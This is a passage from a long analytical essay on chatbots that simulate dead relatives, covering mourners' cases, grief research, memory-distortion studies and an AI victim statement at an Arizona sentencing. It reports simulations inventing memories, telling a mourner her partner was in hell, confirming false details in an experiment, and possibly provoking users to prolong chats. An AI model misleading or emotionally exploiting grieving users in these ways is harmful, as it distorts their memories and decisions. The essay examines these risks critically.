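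Her worry had begun before she used the simulation. She logged on to find out whether he was all right, and although she believed that he was a Christian, she wondered whether he had believed enough. The simulation gave that question a definite and frightening answer. Its later answer had no better basis than the first, but it still comforted her. She seems to have given some weight to what the program wrote about something it had no information about. In the end, she says, she stopped worrying because she thought through what the Bible teaches about people who believe. She did not want to keep the chatbot, telling the magazine, "His memory is good enough now."

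### Why the same service comforted one and frightened the other

Rohrer did not write the comforting replies or the ones about hell, but he did choose the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. At zero, the same opening always produces the same continuation. At higher settings, the model might write "an apple" one time and "a grapefruit" the next. Rohrer set it to 1.0 so that no two simulations would be alike, even if built from identical text. Barbeau resolved never to make a second Jessica, partly because he understood that a new one might get angry with him and stay angry. Another user who copied his method to simulate a dead relative reported on Reddit that the replies were "less great".

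The mourners' own words also shaped much of what the model wrote. Barbeau described a loving girlfriend, and the model wrote loving replies. Angel asked a dead man where he was and whom he had met there, so the model had to continue a ghost story. The addicts may have come from details she supplied, since Cameroun had struggled with addiction and had worked as a counsellor at a treatment centre. When she asked a year later whether he was *still* in hell, her wording made it easy for the model to answer that he had left.

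Block, the film's co-director, gave Beaty a less innocent explanation, that these models are often built to keep a conversation going by any means, such as asking a provoking question as the credit runs out. The timing of Angel's last messages fits this description, but Barbeau's experience does not. When Barbeau said he had things to do, the simulation replied that he should do whatever he wanted and that it would wait. Rohrer said he gave each simulation a limited life because of the cost of running it. He had not expected people to simulate dead relatives, and when he saw Barbeau's post he wrote that he was "kinda scared of the possibilities".

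Barbeau and Angel both agreed to talk to journalists, and the site had replaced its free-form setup with a questionnaire by the time Angel used it. Their stories can't establish how often such a service comforts or frightens people, but they show that a simulated relative can affect a mourner's beliefs about guilt, other people and the afterlife, even when nobody has decided what the mourner should believe.

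### Does grief make people easier to influence?

Amanda Pereira, Jessica's sister, wrote to the Chronicle that grieving people "can be fragile and vulnerable". Most writers on simulated relatives also assume this, and several features of grief make the assumption plausible.

Yearning for a dead person can persist for months or years, and it gives the bereaved a reason to accept an imitation of that person's voice and overlook its faults. Bereaved people also commonly sense that the dead person is near, which is not in itself a sign of illness. Angel looked for Cameroun in her room. Barbeau felt that Jessica's spirit was close to him, in the transcript they were writing together rather than in the software.

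For most people the intensity of grief fades, but in prolonged grief disorder the longing and preoccupation keep disrupting ordinary life. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the rate of the disorder at about 9.8% after a natural death and 49% after a traumatic one, such as an accident, a suicide or a killing. The difference matters for anyone who offers simulations to the bereaved, because the parents of a murdered child are far more likely to have the disorder than the children of a man who died at 85. But the figures don't show that people with the disorder are more easily persuaded.

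Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, suggest that repeated contact with a simulation could reinforce a mourner's attachment. They note that some researchers compare prolonged grief with addiction because similar brain processes seem to be involved. They call this mechanism plausible but not yet established. They also cite a study in which people who wanted to maintain a digital bond with the dead had more severe prolonged grief about five months later. The study measured that wish rather than chatbot use, and severe grief could easily have produced both the wish and the later symptoms.

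In *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out that people's values and aims depend partly on their close relationships, so a death leaves them unsure who they are. Some bereaved parents feel both that they are still parents and that they are not. If a widow uses a simulation while she is working out what she now cares about, it could help her decide, or it could steer her towards an answer that serves somebody else. The reasoning is careful, but Voinea and colleagues present no measurements of these effects.

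The belief that grief makes people suggestible combines several claims that need different evidence. A mourner who sleeps badly and thinks constantly about the dead may pay less attention to what a message says. Attention tests could show this, but they would not show whether the mourner is more ready to agree. A widow may also make worse decisions because she has to make so many at once, about a house, a pension and a funeral, some of them for the first time. And if swindlers take more money from the bereaved than from others, they may just be trying more often, since they can find the bereaved through death notices and expect some to have life insurance money.

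Researchers can measure suggestibility. In one common kind of test, they read people a story, ask misleading questions about it and count how many of the false details people accept. To test whether grief makes people more suggestible, a researcher would compare recently bereaved people with others of the same age, health and education, and ideally test the same people again after their grief had eased. Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 people in Guangdong about their opinions of griefbots. Manevich and Haber, like Voinea and colleagues, argue from theory and earlier research. There is good reason in these works to suspect that grief makes people more suggestible, but none of the researchers measured this effect.

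Even a clear result from such a test would not show how easily a simulated relative could influence a mourner. A mourner might be as sceptical as anyone about salesmen, politicians and ordinary chatbots, and still give way to a simulation of one particular person, as Lyon did to the simulated Charles. If that pattern is typical, a general test of suggestibility would find nothing unusual about the bereaved, even though simulated relatives would still have leverage over them.

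The same death affects people differently. Jessica Pereira's mother, Karen, was a little curious about the simulation, but she avoided the transcript and didn't want to talk to it, because "I know it's not her". Jessica's sister, Amanda, read the transcript and recognised her texting style and bubbly personality, but doubted that this was a healthy way to cope. Only Barbeau, who lived alone, found the conversations healing. Grief alone doesn't explain the difference, and his isolation may have mattered as much.

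### Ten mourners and their chatbots

Interviews with other users suggest the same. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed 10 mourners about how they used chatbots for support. According to Undark (2024), five talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, while the other five used characters in different roles, such as a friend.

Manevich and Haber report that the mourners described the conversations as a safe place to express their feelings and a way to cope with loneliness. Some found it easier to open up to the chatbot than to a therapist or close relatives. They saw it as a temporary aid that helped them work through the loss and keep a sense of connection, not as a replacement for people.

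This is evidence against the idea that mourners who talk to simulated relatives lose touch with reality. It is weaker evidence that simulated relatives are safe, because people who tried a chatbot, hated it and gave up were unlikely to be among the ten participants. The study also can't separate the effect of simulating a dead person's character from the effect of having something to talk to at night. Half the group managed without a simulated relative, but five people on each side are too few for a reliable comparison.

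A mourner who tells a chatbot what she keeps from her family may feel better for it. But she also gives the program far more information that could be used to influence her than a stranger would have, and nobody who knows her sees its replies.

### True and false bonds

Psychologists once expected mourners to detach from the dead. Many now accept that people usually keep a continuing bond, an inner relationship that changes after the death but doesn't end. A daughter may ask herself what her father would have said and find the answer useful, without expecting him to reply.

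Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, argues that a simulation produces only a "pseudo-bond". In her account, a bond exists between two people while both are alive, and after one dies, the survivor normally turns it into an inner presence over time, which no company can withdraw. A chatbot interrupts this change because, unlike a box of old letters, it can answer new questions, so part of the bond stays in a product outside the mourner.

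Lindemann borrows the example of Stella, who chats every night with a simulation of her grandmother Jean. If Stella comes to rely on the simulation, losing it would mean losing a crucial part of her connection with Jean, so she is unlikely to cancel when the price goes up. If "Jean" sends her a link to a T-shirt that would look gorgeous on her, she will probably at least look at it, because she trusts her grandmother's taste. Lindemann suggests that the same trust could even influence how Stella votes.

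She also fears that a simulation can keep a mourner between two worlds, one in which the person is dead and one in which he still answers messages. A man who spoke to Christianity Today seems close to that state. A few times a week, he logged on to apps where he had made characters modeled on his dead daughters, and asked them how school was or whether they wanted to go for ice cream. He said this sometimes helped with the grief.

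Lindemann acknowledges that there was no empirical evidence about how simulations affect grief when she wrote, so her claim that users are likely to become dependent is a prediction. She also allows that people with prolonged grief might benefit, which is why she would treat the systems as medical devices. Her example is Jang Ji-Sung, a South Korean mother who met a virtual version of her seven-year-old daughter, Nayeon, for a television programme. Nayeon had died the day after she began chemotherapy, and Jang had never said goodbye. In the virtual meeting, Jang told her daughter that she had other children to raise and would come to see her later. Jang told Beaty that she had no regrets and that she wouldn't do it again. But this was a single meeting and the programme-makers had scripted Nayeon's part, so it is weak evidence of how people would be affected by a chatbot that is available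 every night and generates its own replies.

Lindemann accepts that wanting to stay close to the dead is normal and often helps. She disputes only whether a program can maintain the bond. The philosophers who invented Stella think it can. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a simulation might help mourners adjust their relationship with the dead rather than abandon it. Manevich and Haber compare griefbots to what the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called a transitional object, such as the blanket that helps a small child bear its mother's absence. Children eventually leave the blanket behind. Griefbots differ from it in that they can send mourners messages, and other people can change what those messages say.

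Barbeau's history doesn't fully support either side. His bond with Pereira was causing trouble long before he had a chatbot. In 2013 he decided to live his life in her name. He bought her family Christmas presents that he couldn't afford and labelled them "from Jessica", and he later admitted that this attitude had not been particularly healthy. After he began using the simulation, he seemed to need her less.

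On the other hand, he treated the simulation as something he could lose, as Lindemann would predict. The first conversation had used up almost half of its time. He had once watched another of Rohrer's characters beg him to save it as its time ran out, and he didn't want to see the Jessica simulation do the same, so he kept later conversations short. In March 2021, the day after a bad birthday, he talked to it for about 20 minutes and stopped with roughly a third of its time left. He was saving the rest in case he really needed it, though he was surprised to find that most days he didn't.

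## Speaking as the dead or about them: a 2026 study

Barbeau's simulation wrote to him as Jessica, but it could instead have been a narrator that wrote about her. *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, by Jack Manning and four colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, examines what difference this makes to mourners. In the study, 16 people who had lost a relative or close friend tried a first-person version and a third-person version, which introduced itself as something like a family archivist.

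The participants were between 22 and 50 years old. Ten of them chose a grandparent, and nobody chose a husband, wife or child. Twelve had lost the person at least three years earlier. The results therefore come mostly from people with an old and fairly ordinary loss, not from new widows or the parents of dead children. (The paper is also careless about some of the relationships. In different places it describes one woman's simulated relative as her grandmother, her mother and her sister.)

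### How the sessions worked

Each participant filled in a short survey about the dead person's character and way of talking. The researchers worked from this and what the participant told them at the start of the session, without an archive of letters or messages. During the Zoom session, one researcher stayed on camera throughout. Another said hello, turned off the camera and became the "operator", who pasted each of the participant's messages into ChatGPT, checked GPT-4's answer and copied it into the Zoom chat, usually with light edits. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz setup, in which a hidden person operates the system, though here the participants had met the operator.

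Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, and the researchers varied which version came first so that practice with one would not always favour the other. Afterwards they interviewed the participants and compared their answers with the chat logs.

The simulation was clumsy by 2026 standards. It used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and replied more slowly than commercial services, which answer in seconds. It was also unusually safe, because a person read every reply before the mourner saw it.

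### "Champ"

Most participants found the first-person version more vivid. A 30-year-old man felt he was "actually talking with my grandpa". The chat window showed only typed text, but a 22-year-old who had lost a friend exclaimed, "Oh my God! To hear that in her voice, that's crazy!"

CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost, what would you want*, states that participants preferred the first person "across the board", but the paper reports exceptions. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and found the other "almost too real". Another woman thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, because the narrator's long descriptive paragraphs happened to match the way her grandmother "just talked at you" instead of having a dialogue.

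In both versions, participants cared most about whether the words felt right. One young man's simulated stepfather got the background details right but called the young man "champ", which his real stepfather would never have done. The participant nearly ended the session. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he told the researchers. A 50-year-old woman noticed that her simulated grandmother used several Spanish endearments, when her real grandmother would only have said "mija". She took it "with a grain of salt" and carried on. Another participant complained that the replies were too long and dry, more like email than texting, and wanted emojis.

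Manning and colleagues conclude that mourners put emotional accuracy before factual accuracy. That may be partly because mourners could check only the emotional accuracy, since they often asked about things they had forgotten or had never known. A grandson knows what his grandfather used to call him but may know little about his grandfather's college years, so he would notice a wrong nickname more easily than a wrong anecdote. Either way, a mourner is fairly likely to accept a false statement, even an invented memory, if it is in familiar words, so a controller who wanted to be believed would gain more from learning pet names than dates.

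The right tone can also make a general remark seem personal. One participant, who had lost a family friend 20 years earlier, was struck when the simulation asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The participant wondered afterwards, "How did the bot bring that up?" The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people.

### "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path"

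The choice between first and third person mattered less than the researchers expected. Several participants began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, even when its message opened with "Your grandfather was". Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

The 30-year-old man called the third-person version "Grandpa", told it he was unsure whether he was on the right path, and asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?" It described in the third person what his grandfather would have said. He replied, "That sounds like him," and added that his grandfather was often quiet but his words stayed with people.

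This exchange is the closest the study comes to showing influence. The man had a real decision or doubt about his own life, asked for guidance, and accepted the answer as typical of his grandfather. But the answer came from GPT-4, which had only a short description of the grandfather and no knowledge of what he would have thought about his grandson's path. If an unnamed chatbot had given the same answer, the man could have judged only whether it was sensible. Here he also judged whether it sounded like his grandfather, and a good likeness could have made him take mediocre advice more seriously.

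He may not have raised the subject unprompted. In a similar exchange, which CU Boulder gives as an example of participants ignoring the third person, the simulation first asks, "Is there something you want your grandpa's advice on?" A provider that wanted mourners to consult it about their decisions could add a question like that to every conversation.

Calling a narrator "Grandpa" may not mean that a participant saw the chatbot as a person. One participant explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" People also talk to objects, and a chat window invites them to write to somebody. Some participants had just spent 20 minutes with the first-person version and may have kept addressing the chatbot as their relative out of habit, but the paper does not report whether order made a difference. The finding still matters for proposals to use third-person speech as a safeguard,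 because these participants addressed the narrator as their relative within minutes, without any encouragement.

### What the researchers did not measure

Manning and colleagues set out to learn how the two versions felt and did not test whether either one changed anyone's mind. They did not ask the grandson how he saw his path before and after the conversation, or find out later what he did about it. Even if they had recorded people's choices, comparing the two versions could not have shown how much influence the relative's identity adds, because both versions drew on the dead relative and no group talked to an ordinary chatbot.

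The researchers also did not study long-term use, since each participant had a single session. All 16 said they would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder, but the researchers had recruited only people who were willing to try it. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) summed up the results as positive, which fairly describes how people felt after an hour with a researcher present. But Manning, whose sister died when they were both children, told the university that it was "a very scary thought" to imagine himself at 11, late at night and unsupervised, with ChatGPT answering as his sister.

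Participants also worried about long-term use. The man with the simulated stepfather was unsure he would like the person he would become if he "kept using this always". More often, participants worried about someone else. One woman's brother was still asking, months after a death, how the dead woman could have done this to him. She feared that he would get addicted to looking for an explanation and that "no answer would ever be enough". These worries are guesses about the future, and people tend to think others are easier to influence than themselves. But she knew her brother, and the study did not include the kind of user she described, someone with one painful question and a machine that always has another answer.

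### The case that users are only pretending

When the grandson wrote "if you were here", he showed that he knew his grandfather was not. Some philosophers would say that he was playing a game and that nobody had deceived him.

Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, developed this argument against the philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben, who fear that people who start using chatbots to remember the dead will end up using them to replace the dead. Krueger and Osler reply that users can feel how little a chatbot can offer in return. When a mourner tells it about her day, it has no day of its own to describe. They call this "thin reciprocity" and think it helps her accept that the old relationship has changed.

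They also argue that using such a chatbot is an act of imagination. People held imaginary conversations with the dead long before chatbots existed. When Kuyda wrote to the simulation of her friend Roman, she was "not fooled" but joined in "something like a game of make-believe". They compare her to the musician Holly Herndon, who works with a neural network called Spawn as if it were a fellow artist, though she knows it is not conscious.

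Kurzweil and Story, in *Chatbots of the dead*, explain the game with the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that fiction works through props, which guide what people imagine. In a 1967 letter, Kurzweil's grandmother told her husband about a ten-cent raise, and when Kurzweil reads it she pictures his face as he takes in the news. A chatbot is a prop that responds, so they liken it to a play in which the audience takes part. They use this idea to reinterpret a famous story about ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary asked for time alone with it, and he concluded that simple programs could cause delusions in normal people. Kurzweil and Story find this patronising and think she was more likely role-playing therapy, which was what the program was for.

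Much of what happened in Colorado fits this account. Manning and colleagues describe the simulations as "illusions that participants actively sustained". When a reply jarred, people overlooked it, took a break or changed the subject to get the conversation going again. Somebody who believed that her grandmother was typing would have had no reason to work at sustaining the illusion. The young man whose stepfather called him "champ" behaved like a theatregoer who can't get back into the play after an actor gets a line wrong.

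Other reactions are harder to explain as play. Make-believe usually ends with the game, but one woman said that the first-person version was giving her "the closure I needed so bad", which presumably was meant to last after the chat. The woman with the Spanish-speaking grandmother remembered her grandmother's promise, made when she was a child, to visit her after death. She thanked the simulation for keeping the promise and typed, "I'd like for you to come to me again." She may have been playing a part with great feeling, or she may have thought that her grandmother had found a way to reach her, as Jane Lyon did when she heard the raps. She would have typed the same words in either case, so the chat log can't show which it was. It would help to know whether she later told her family about the visit.

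The Colorado findings suggest that knowing the facts does not stop a person from responding as if the dead had addressed them, a point the pretence account leaves out. The participants already knew that they were talking to a simulation, and the facilitator had stressed it at the start, so a reminder on the screen would have told them nothing new. Fabry and Alfano, in *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age*, argue that simulations of the dead can act as "affective scaffolds", outside supports that shape a mourner's emotions, and compare these simulations with older technologies. A photograph can make a widow cry although she knows it is paper, so this kind of emotional effect does not depend on a mistake about what the object is.

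### Manipulation without a false belief

Even if Krueger and Osler are right that users are never fooled, users could still be manipulated, because manipulation doesn't always work by giving people false beliefs. A living mother who says she will just spend Christmas on her own may be telling the truth, and her son may still cancel his holiday out of guilt. After her death, a simulation of her could send him the same sentence on the day he tries to end his subscription. He would know that nobody was going to be alone, but if he kept paying because the message hurt, the company would have exploited a weakness without deceiving him.

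A mourner can also know that she is talking to a chatbot and still believe something false it tells her. Ruth, in the earlier example, could have known that "Father" was software and still have mistaken Peter's opinion about the house for her husband's. Fiction often misleads people this way. Audiences at Shakespeare's *Richard III* know they are watching an actor, yet many have taken their idea of the real king from the play.

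Pretence offers some protection. Home's influence over Jane Lyon depended on her belief that Charles was in the room. If she had thought of the séances as theatre, she probably would not have signed away £24,000 of stock after hearing raps in a cab. A simulated relative's orders should have little power over someone who regards it as a character. It is more likely to influence them through advice that seems in character, as with the grandson, or through their wish to keep up the pretence.

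The philosophers who defend these chatbots do not claim that pretending protects users from the companies that sell the chatbots. Krueger and Osler leave commercial motives out of their main argument, but at the end they accept that a firm has a reason to prolong people's grief if it earns more the longer they chat. Kurzweil and Story imagine a company that charges a small fee to unlock a chatbot's "caring" traits. A mourner who regards every caring word as part of a game could still pay the fee.

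## Invented memories: 26 mourners in China

A mourner who knows that a simulated relative is software may still not know which of its stories are true. After months of conversation, she may also forget which stories she already knew and which she first read on the screen. Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai describe this problem in *Remember You*, for which they interviewed 26 people in China. Each had talked to a simulation for at least a month, two of them for two years.

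Half of the interviewees had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The others had simulated an uncle, a brother, a boyfriend, a friend, a teacher and, for a 17-year-old, a celebrity she admired. Seventeen used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, which has since closed the chatbot's companion feature. Most interviewees had therefore made the simulation themselves, and what they put into it affected what they later remembered.

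### Choosing, correcting, idealising

A 29-year-old woman told Doubao about warm memories of her grandmother, her grandmother's illnesses and some regrets from her youth. She left out anything that might shame the family. Another woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love, and a young man listed his friend's favourite phrases. Some mourners also cloned the dead person's voice from old recordings.

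Some users objected when the replies sounded wrong. A 40-year-old woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More often, people gently interrupted the conversation. One man excused the software's memory lapses because his uncle had been old and it was normal for him to forget things, much as Barbeau excused the Jessica simulation's mistakes.

Mourners can correct only the mistakes they recognise. After months of correction, a simulation may make fewer obvious errors, leaving them less reason to doubt the statements they can't check.

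The software also built its replies on what users had entered, so the memories they had chosen kept coming back to them. A 19-year-old said her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that chatting had deepened them. The woman who had corrected her simulated father said she would "gradually forget" his stubbornness and stern side, "because I don't want my father to become like that". Since her father was dead, she may have meant the simulation, or she may no longer have been separating the two.

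Many users also told the simulation about their present lives. A 20-year-old man showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of his village and felt that the relationship was continuing.

### The scarf

The woman who had kept the family's secrets out of Doubao showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. "It was very windy that day," the simulation replied. It said the grandmother had told her granddaughter to wear her scarf, but the granddaughter hadn't wanted to and had "wrapped it all around my neck instead".

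The woman began to wonder whether this had really happened. "I don't seem to have a memory of it," she told the interviewers.

The software very probably invented the scene. She had supplied the material about her grandmother herself, so it is unlikely to have contained a story she didn't know. The photograph may have shown a scarf, but it could not have shown an argument about who should wear it. Still, she may have forgotten a windy day that did happen. Rebecca Nolan could be sure that the camping trip her simulated father described had never taken place, because a child would probably remember going camping with her father. It is harder to be sure that a smaller, more ordinary event never happened.

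The scarf is the only example Li and Lan give of a mourner unable to tell a real memory from an invented one, and they don't report how many others felt the same. Even this woman noticed that something was wrong. The interviewers may have encouraged such doubts, since their list of questions included whether the AI had "subtly influenced your actual memories of the deceased". But interviews are likely to miss the most serious cases, because someone who had fully absorbed the story would remember the scarf as real and have nothing to report.

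Li and Lan describe a sequence in which users first strengthen their memories, then idealise the dead person, and later confuse old memories with new ones. Their examples don't establish that order. The 19-year-old whose memories had deepened had used her simulation for a year, longer than the woman who was forgetting her father's sternness (three months) or the woman with the scarf (six months). All three effects seem possible, but nobody has followed mourners over time to find out which comes first or how often each happens.

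### Why an invented answer might be believed

Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, offers an explanation in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in the journal Philosophy & Technology in November 2026. She uses "mnemonic distortion" to mean the process by which a simulation's inventions become part of what the mourner remembers about the dead person.

According to SmarterArticles' summary, Ward starts her argument from the different origins of a simulation's answers. A simulated mother may repeat something the real mother wrote, extrapolate from her known opinions, or make something up. The mourner can't tell which, because every answer appears in the same window, in the same style and apparently from the same speaker. Ward calls this "boundary conflation".

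Ward explains why the mourner would believe the inventions by comparing the simulation to a biography of an author the reader already knows well. Much of the book matches what the reader knows, so she trusts the parts that are new to her, and her picture of the author changes. If the biographer invented some of those parts, the reader can't tell which from the book alone. Similarly, a simulated mother who gets the nicknames and family jokes right will seem reliable about an afternoon her daughter can't recall.

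Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models, that they think a source is more capable if it responds to them, and that grief can impair thinking. She concludes that material from the software will then help shape the mourner's idea of her mother, and at worst will replace what she remembered before.

The account of how the answers are produced is hard to dispute for any simulation that writes new text, though it doesn't apply to one like Fredbot, which returned only exact quotations. The comparison with a biography is less convincing. Readers trust biographies partly because they expect the biographer to have checked the facts, whereas a mourner who has noticed her simulated father inventing a camping trip may read his next story as fiction. The study in Colorado suggests that people can sometimes trust a simulation even when they know how it works, since participants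 there cared more about whether a reply sounded right than whether its facts were correct.

Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward replies that they will get information anyway. A woman who asks her simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought of it, whereas an old photograph of him contains no new claims. But Ward thinks distortion depends on design and is not inevitable. Software that marked its invented answers would remove much of the problem she describes.

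### Experiments with false memories

Researchers have shown that a chatbot can give people false memories, though not yet with a simulated relative. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered misleading questions about a robbery they had seen. Each person answered in a survey, a chat with a fixed script, or a conversation with a generative chatbot that wrote its own replies.

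| How people met the misleading questions | False memories straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |

People who used the generative chatbot formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group. The scripted chatbot's result was closer to the survey's, so most of the additional effect seems to have come from the language model's replies rather than the chat format. The generative chatbot told people that their mistaken answers were correct, and it kept suggesting false details, such as a robber's tattoo, when they were unsure about them.

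A simulated grandmother can do something similar without anyone intending it, by confirming a half-memory and adding details such as the weather. But the experiment's chatbot was designed to mislead, and Doubao presumably wasn't. The participants were also remembering strangers they had seen once, while a granddaughter has years of memories to compare with a new story. Those memories could protect her, or they could make another plausible story easy to believe. The gap in false memories between the chatbot and survey groups also shrank over a week, from about 15 percentage points to fewer than 8. False memories had become more common in the survey group, so ordinary leading questions eventually accounted for much of the effect.

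In earlier work cited in the experiment's paper, people who met a false suggestion several times were more likely to remember it as real. Many chatbots now repeat themselves across conversations because they store summaries and biographical details and use them in later replies, as *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection* explains. If Doubao had saved the scarf as a fact about the grandmother, it could have mentioned the scarf again a month later. The story would then have felt familiar, and the woman might have mistaken that familiarity for a memory.

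Li and Lan cite a 2025 study by Pat Pataranutaporn, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and others, which found that AI-edited images and videos can also implant false memories. This matters for services that animate old family photographs, because the animations show gestures the dead person may never have made.

In an experiment, researchers could ask mourners to write down what they remember before they start using a simulation, and then collect the events that the simulation invents over several months. Later they would mix these with equally plausible events that the mourners had never read about, and ask the mourners which ones really happened. If mourners accepted 30% of the inventions they had read and 10% of the unfamiliar events, the conversations would account for the 20-point difference. To measure how much of the influence comes from the grandmother's voice, researchers would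 need another group who read the same inventions from an unnamed chatbot.

### Memory without chatbots

People misremember the dead even without software. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist admits to not trusting memories of their own life and sees no reason to trust those of a dead loved one, except "because I desperately want to". Ward accepts that remembering always involves some reconstruction. This doesn't make the simulation harmless. The story about the scarf could have an effect only because memories can change, so it matters who keeps adding to them.

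Families also add to people's memories. An aunt who has told the story of a wedding many times has probably embellished it, and her nieces may now "remember" things that happened before they were born. Ward acknowledges that a sibling's version of events can change one's own. But the aunt was usually at the wedding, other guests can contradict her, and her nieces know that it is her version. The simulated grandmother told her story as the only other person who had been there, to a woman who couldn't remember the day. Families can do more harm than this, since an aunt may lie on purpose and for years, but it is harder for her to do it in the dead woman's own voice.

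A stronger defence of these simulations is that their users largely write them. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, from King's College London, describes how researchers tried several such systems and entered more and more information about themselves. The bots repeated the researchers' exact phrasing in stiff replies, and attempts at personalisation only made the conversations feel more artificial. If a simulation mostly returns what its user typed, it can't add much to her memory. One of Lu and colleagues' interviewees also expected errors to make it obvious that the simulation was a machine, saying that one very different from the real person would seem "ridiculous".

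That is probably true of large errors, but not of small additions in the right tone, and the users in *Remember You* often repaired or excused the mistakes they did notice. Writing the simulation oneself doesn't prevent distortion either. A daughter who leaves out her father's temper will talk every night to a father without one, and after a year she may remember him that way. She may prefer this, and it is not obvious that anyone else should object.

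Some changes of this kind help people. A 24-year-old in the study felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulation about it, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. In ten years she may falsely remember having been forgiven, although her real grandmother might well have forgiven her too.

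### What Mother always wanted

People are unlikely to make an important decision because of a scarf, but they do make such decisions because of what they believe a parent wanted. Anyone who can change that belief can change their reasons for acting.

Suppose a simulated mother mentions to her daughter, Helen, several times in the spring that she always hoped her two children would keep the family house. Helen doesn't specifically remember this, but it sounds like her mother. In the autumn, her brother offers to buy her half at a good price, and she refuses because she believes their mother always wanted them to keep it together. She may have stopped using the simulation by then. If a solicitor asked whether a chatbot had advised her, she might honestly say no.

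Jane Lyon was better placed than Helen in one respect, because she knew which instructions had come through Home and could reject them all at once when she stopped believing in him. Helen could decide the simulation was worthless and still keep the memory it gave her, because she no longer connects the two.

Among the people Li and Lan interviewed, such a wish most likely came from the mourners themselves. If the woman who was forgetting her father's sternness asked the simulation whether to leave her job, a gentle father she had largely created might approve, when her real father would have told her to stay. She would then be following her own wishes while believing she had his blessing.

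A chatbot leaves better evidence than an aunt does. If the provider keeps the transcripts, Helen can search them for "house" and see whether she or the simulation first mentioned her mother's wish. But she would have to suspect the memory before she thought to look.

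## Does a dead speaker persuade more? A court statement and the experiments

On 1 May 2025, an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey spoke in Judge Todd Lang's courtroom in Phoenix, Arizona. Lang had never met Pelkey, whereas nearly all the mourners described so far had known and loved the person they were trying to reach.

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, at a red light after a road-rage confrontation. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but those verdicts were overturned because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

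Before an American judge passes sentence, the victim's family can make victim impact statements, which describe what the crime has done to them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had for two years kept a list of what she would say, but she got stuck when she sat down to write. "I couldn't help hear his voice in my head," she told NPR in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. So she wrote a speech for him, and she and her husband, who works in technology, turned it into a video.

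### The video and the sentence

The likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and a profile of his voice. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been. The video included some genuine footage of him between the synthetic parts.

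"I loved that AI," Lang said from the bench. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that he added that it felt genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas reflected the character he had heard about that day. Lang remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, and then imposed the maximum.

Lang gave a sentence of ten and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal ruling, prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* cites a local television report that the sentence was one year above the prosecutors' request, which would make the request nine and a half. Ten and a half years was the presumptive term, which an Arizona judge gives unless there is a reason to go higher or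 lower. It was also the most Lang could give, because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors.

Wales said in an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that she had wanted "to make a judge feel". More than a year later, she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had intended to sway the judge. Lang praised the video and then imposed a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested, which suggests but does not prove that the video added at least a year.

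But the likeness had offered forgiveness, and if Lang had followed its example, he would have been lenient. The video could have led to a heavier sentence only indirectly, perhaps by making Pelkey seem such a good man that killing him deserved more punishment. That is quite possible, and it fits Wales's other stated aim of humanising her brother. Influence of this kind differs from that on Jane Lyon, who followed a dead man's apparent wishes.

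Many other things could explain the sentence. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people had sent Lang written statements and that 10 spoke in court while a slideshow showed pictures of Pelkey with his family. The family had asked for the maximum. Lang may also have decided on the presumptive term before seeing the video. The sentence rules out only the possibility that the forgiveness led Lang to go below the maximum.

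Lang's remarks are better evidence than the number. He believed in an "obvious forgiveness" that never happened, since Pelkey could not have forgiven Horcasitas for killing him, and he formed that belief at least partly from a script by Pelkey's sister. But other evidence may also have influenced him. Lang said the forgiveness matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character, and Pelkey's brother had read out a statement that Pelkey himself had written, which prosecutors later described as consistent with the video. Lang might also have believed Wales if she had just stood up and said, "Chris would have forgiven you."

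### The appeal

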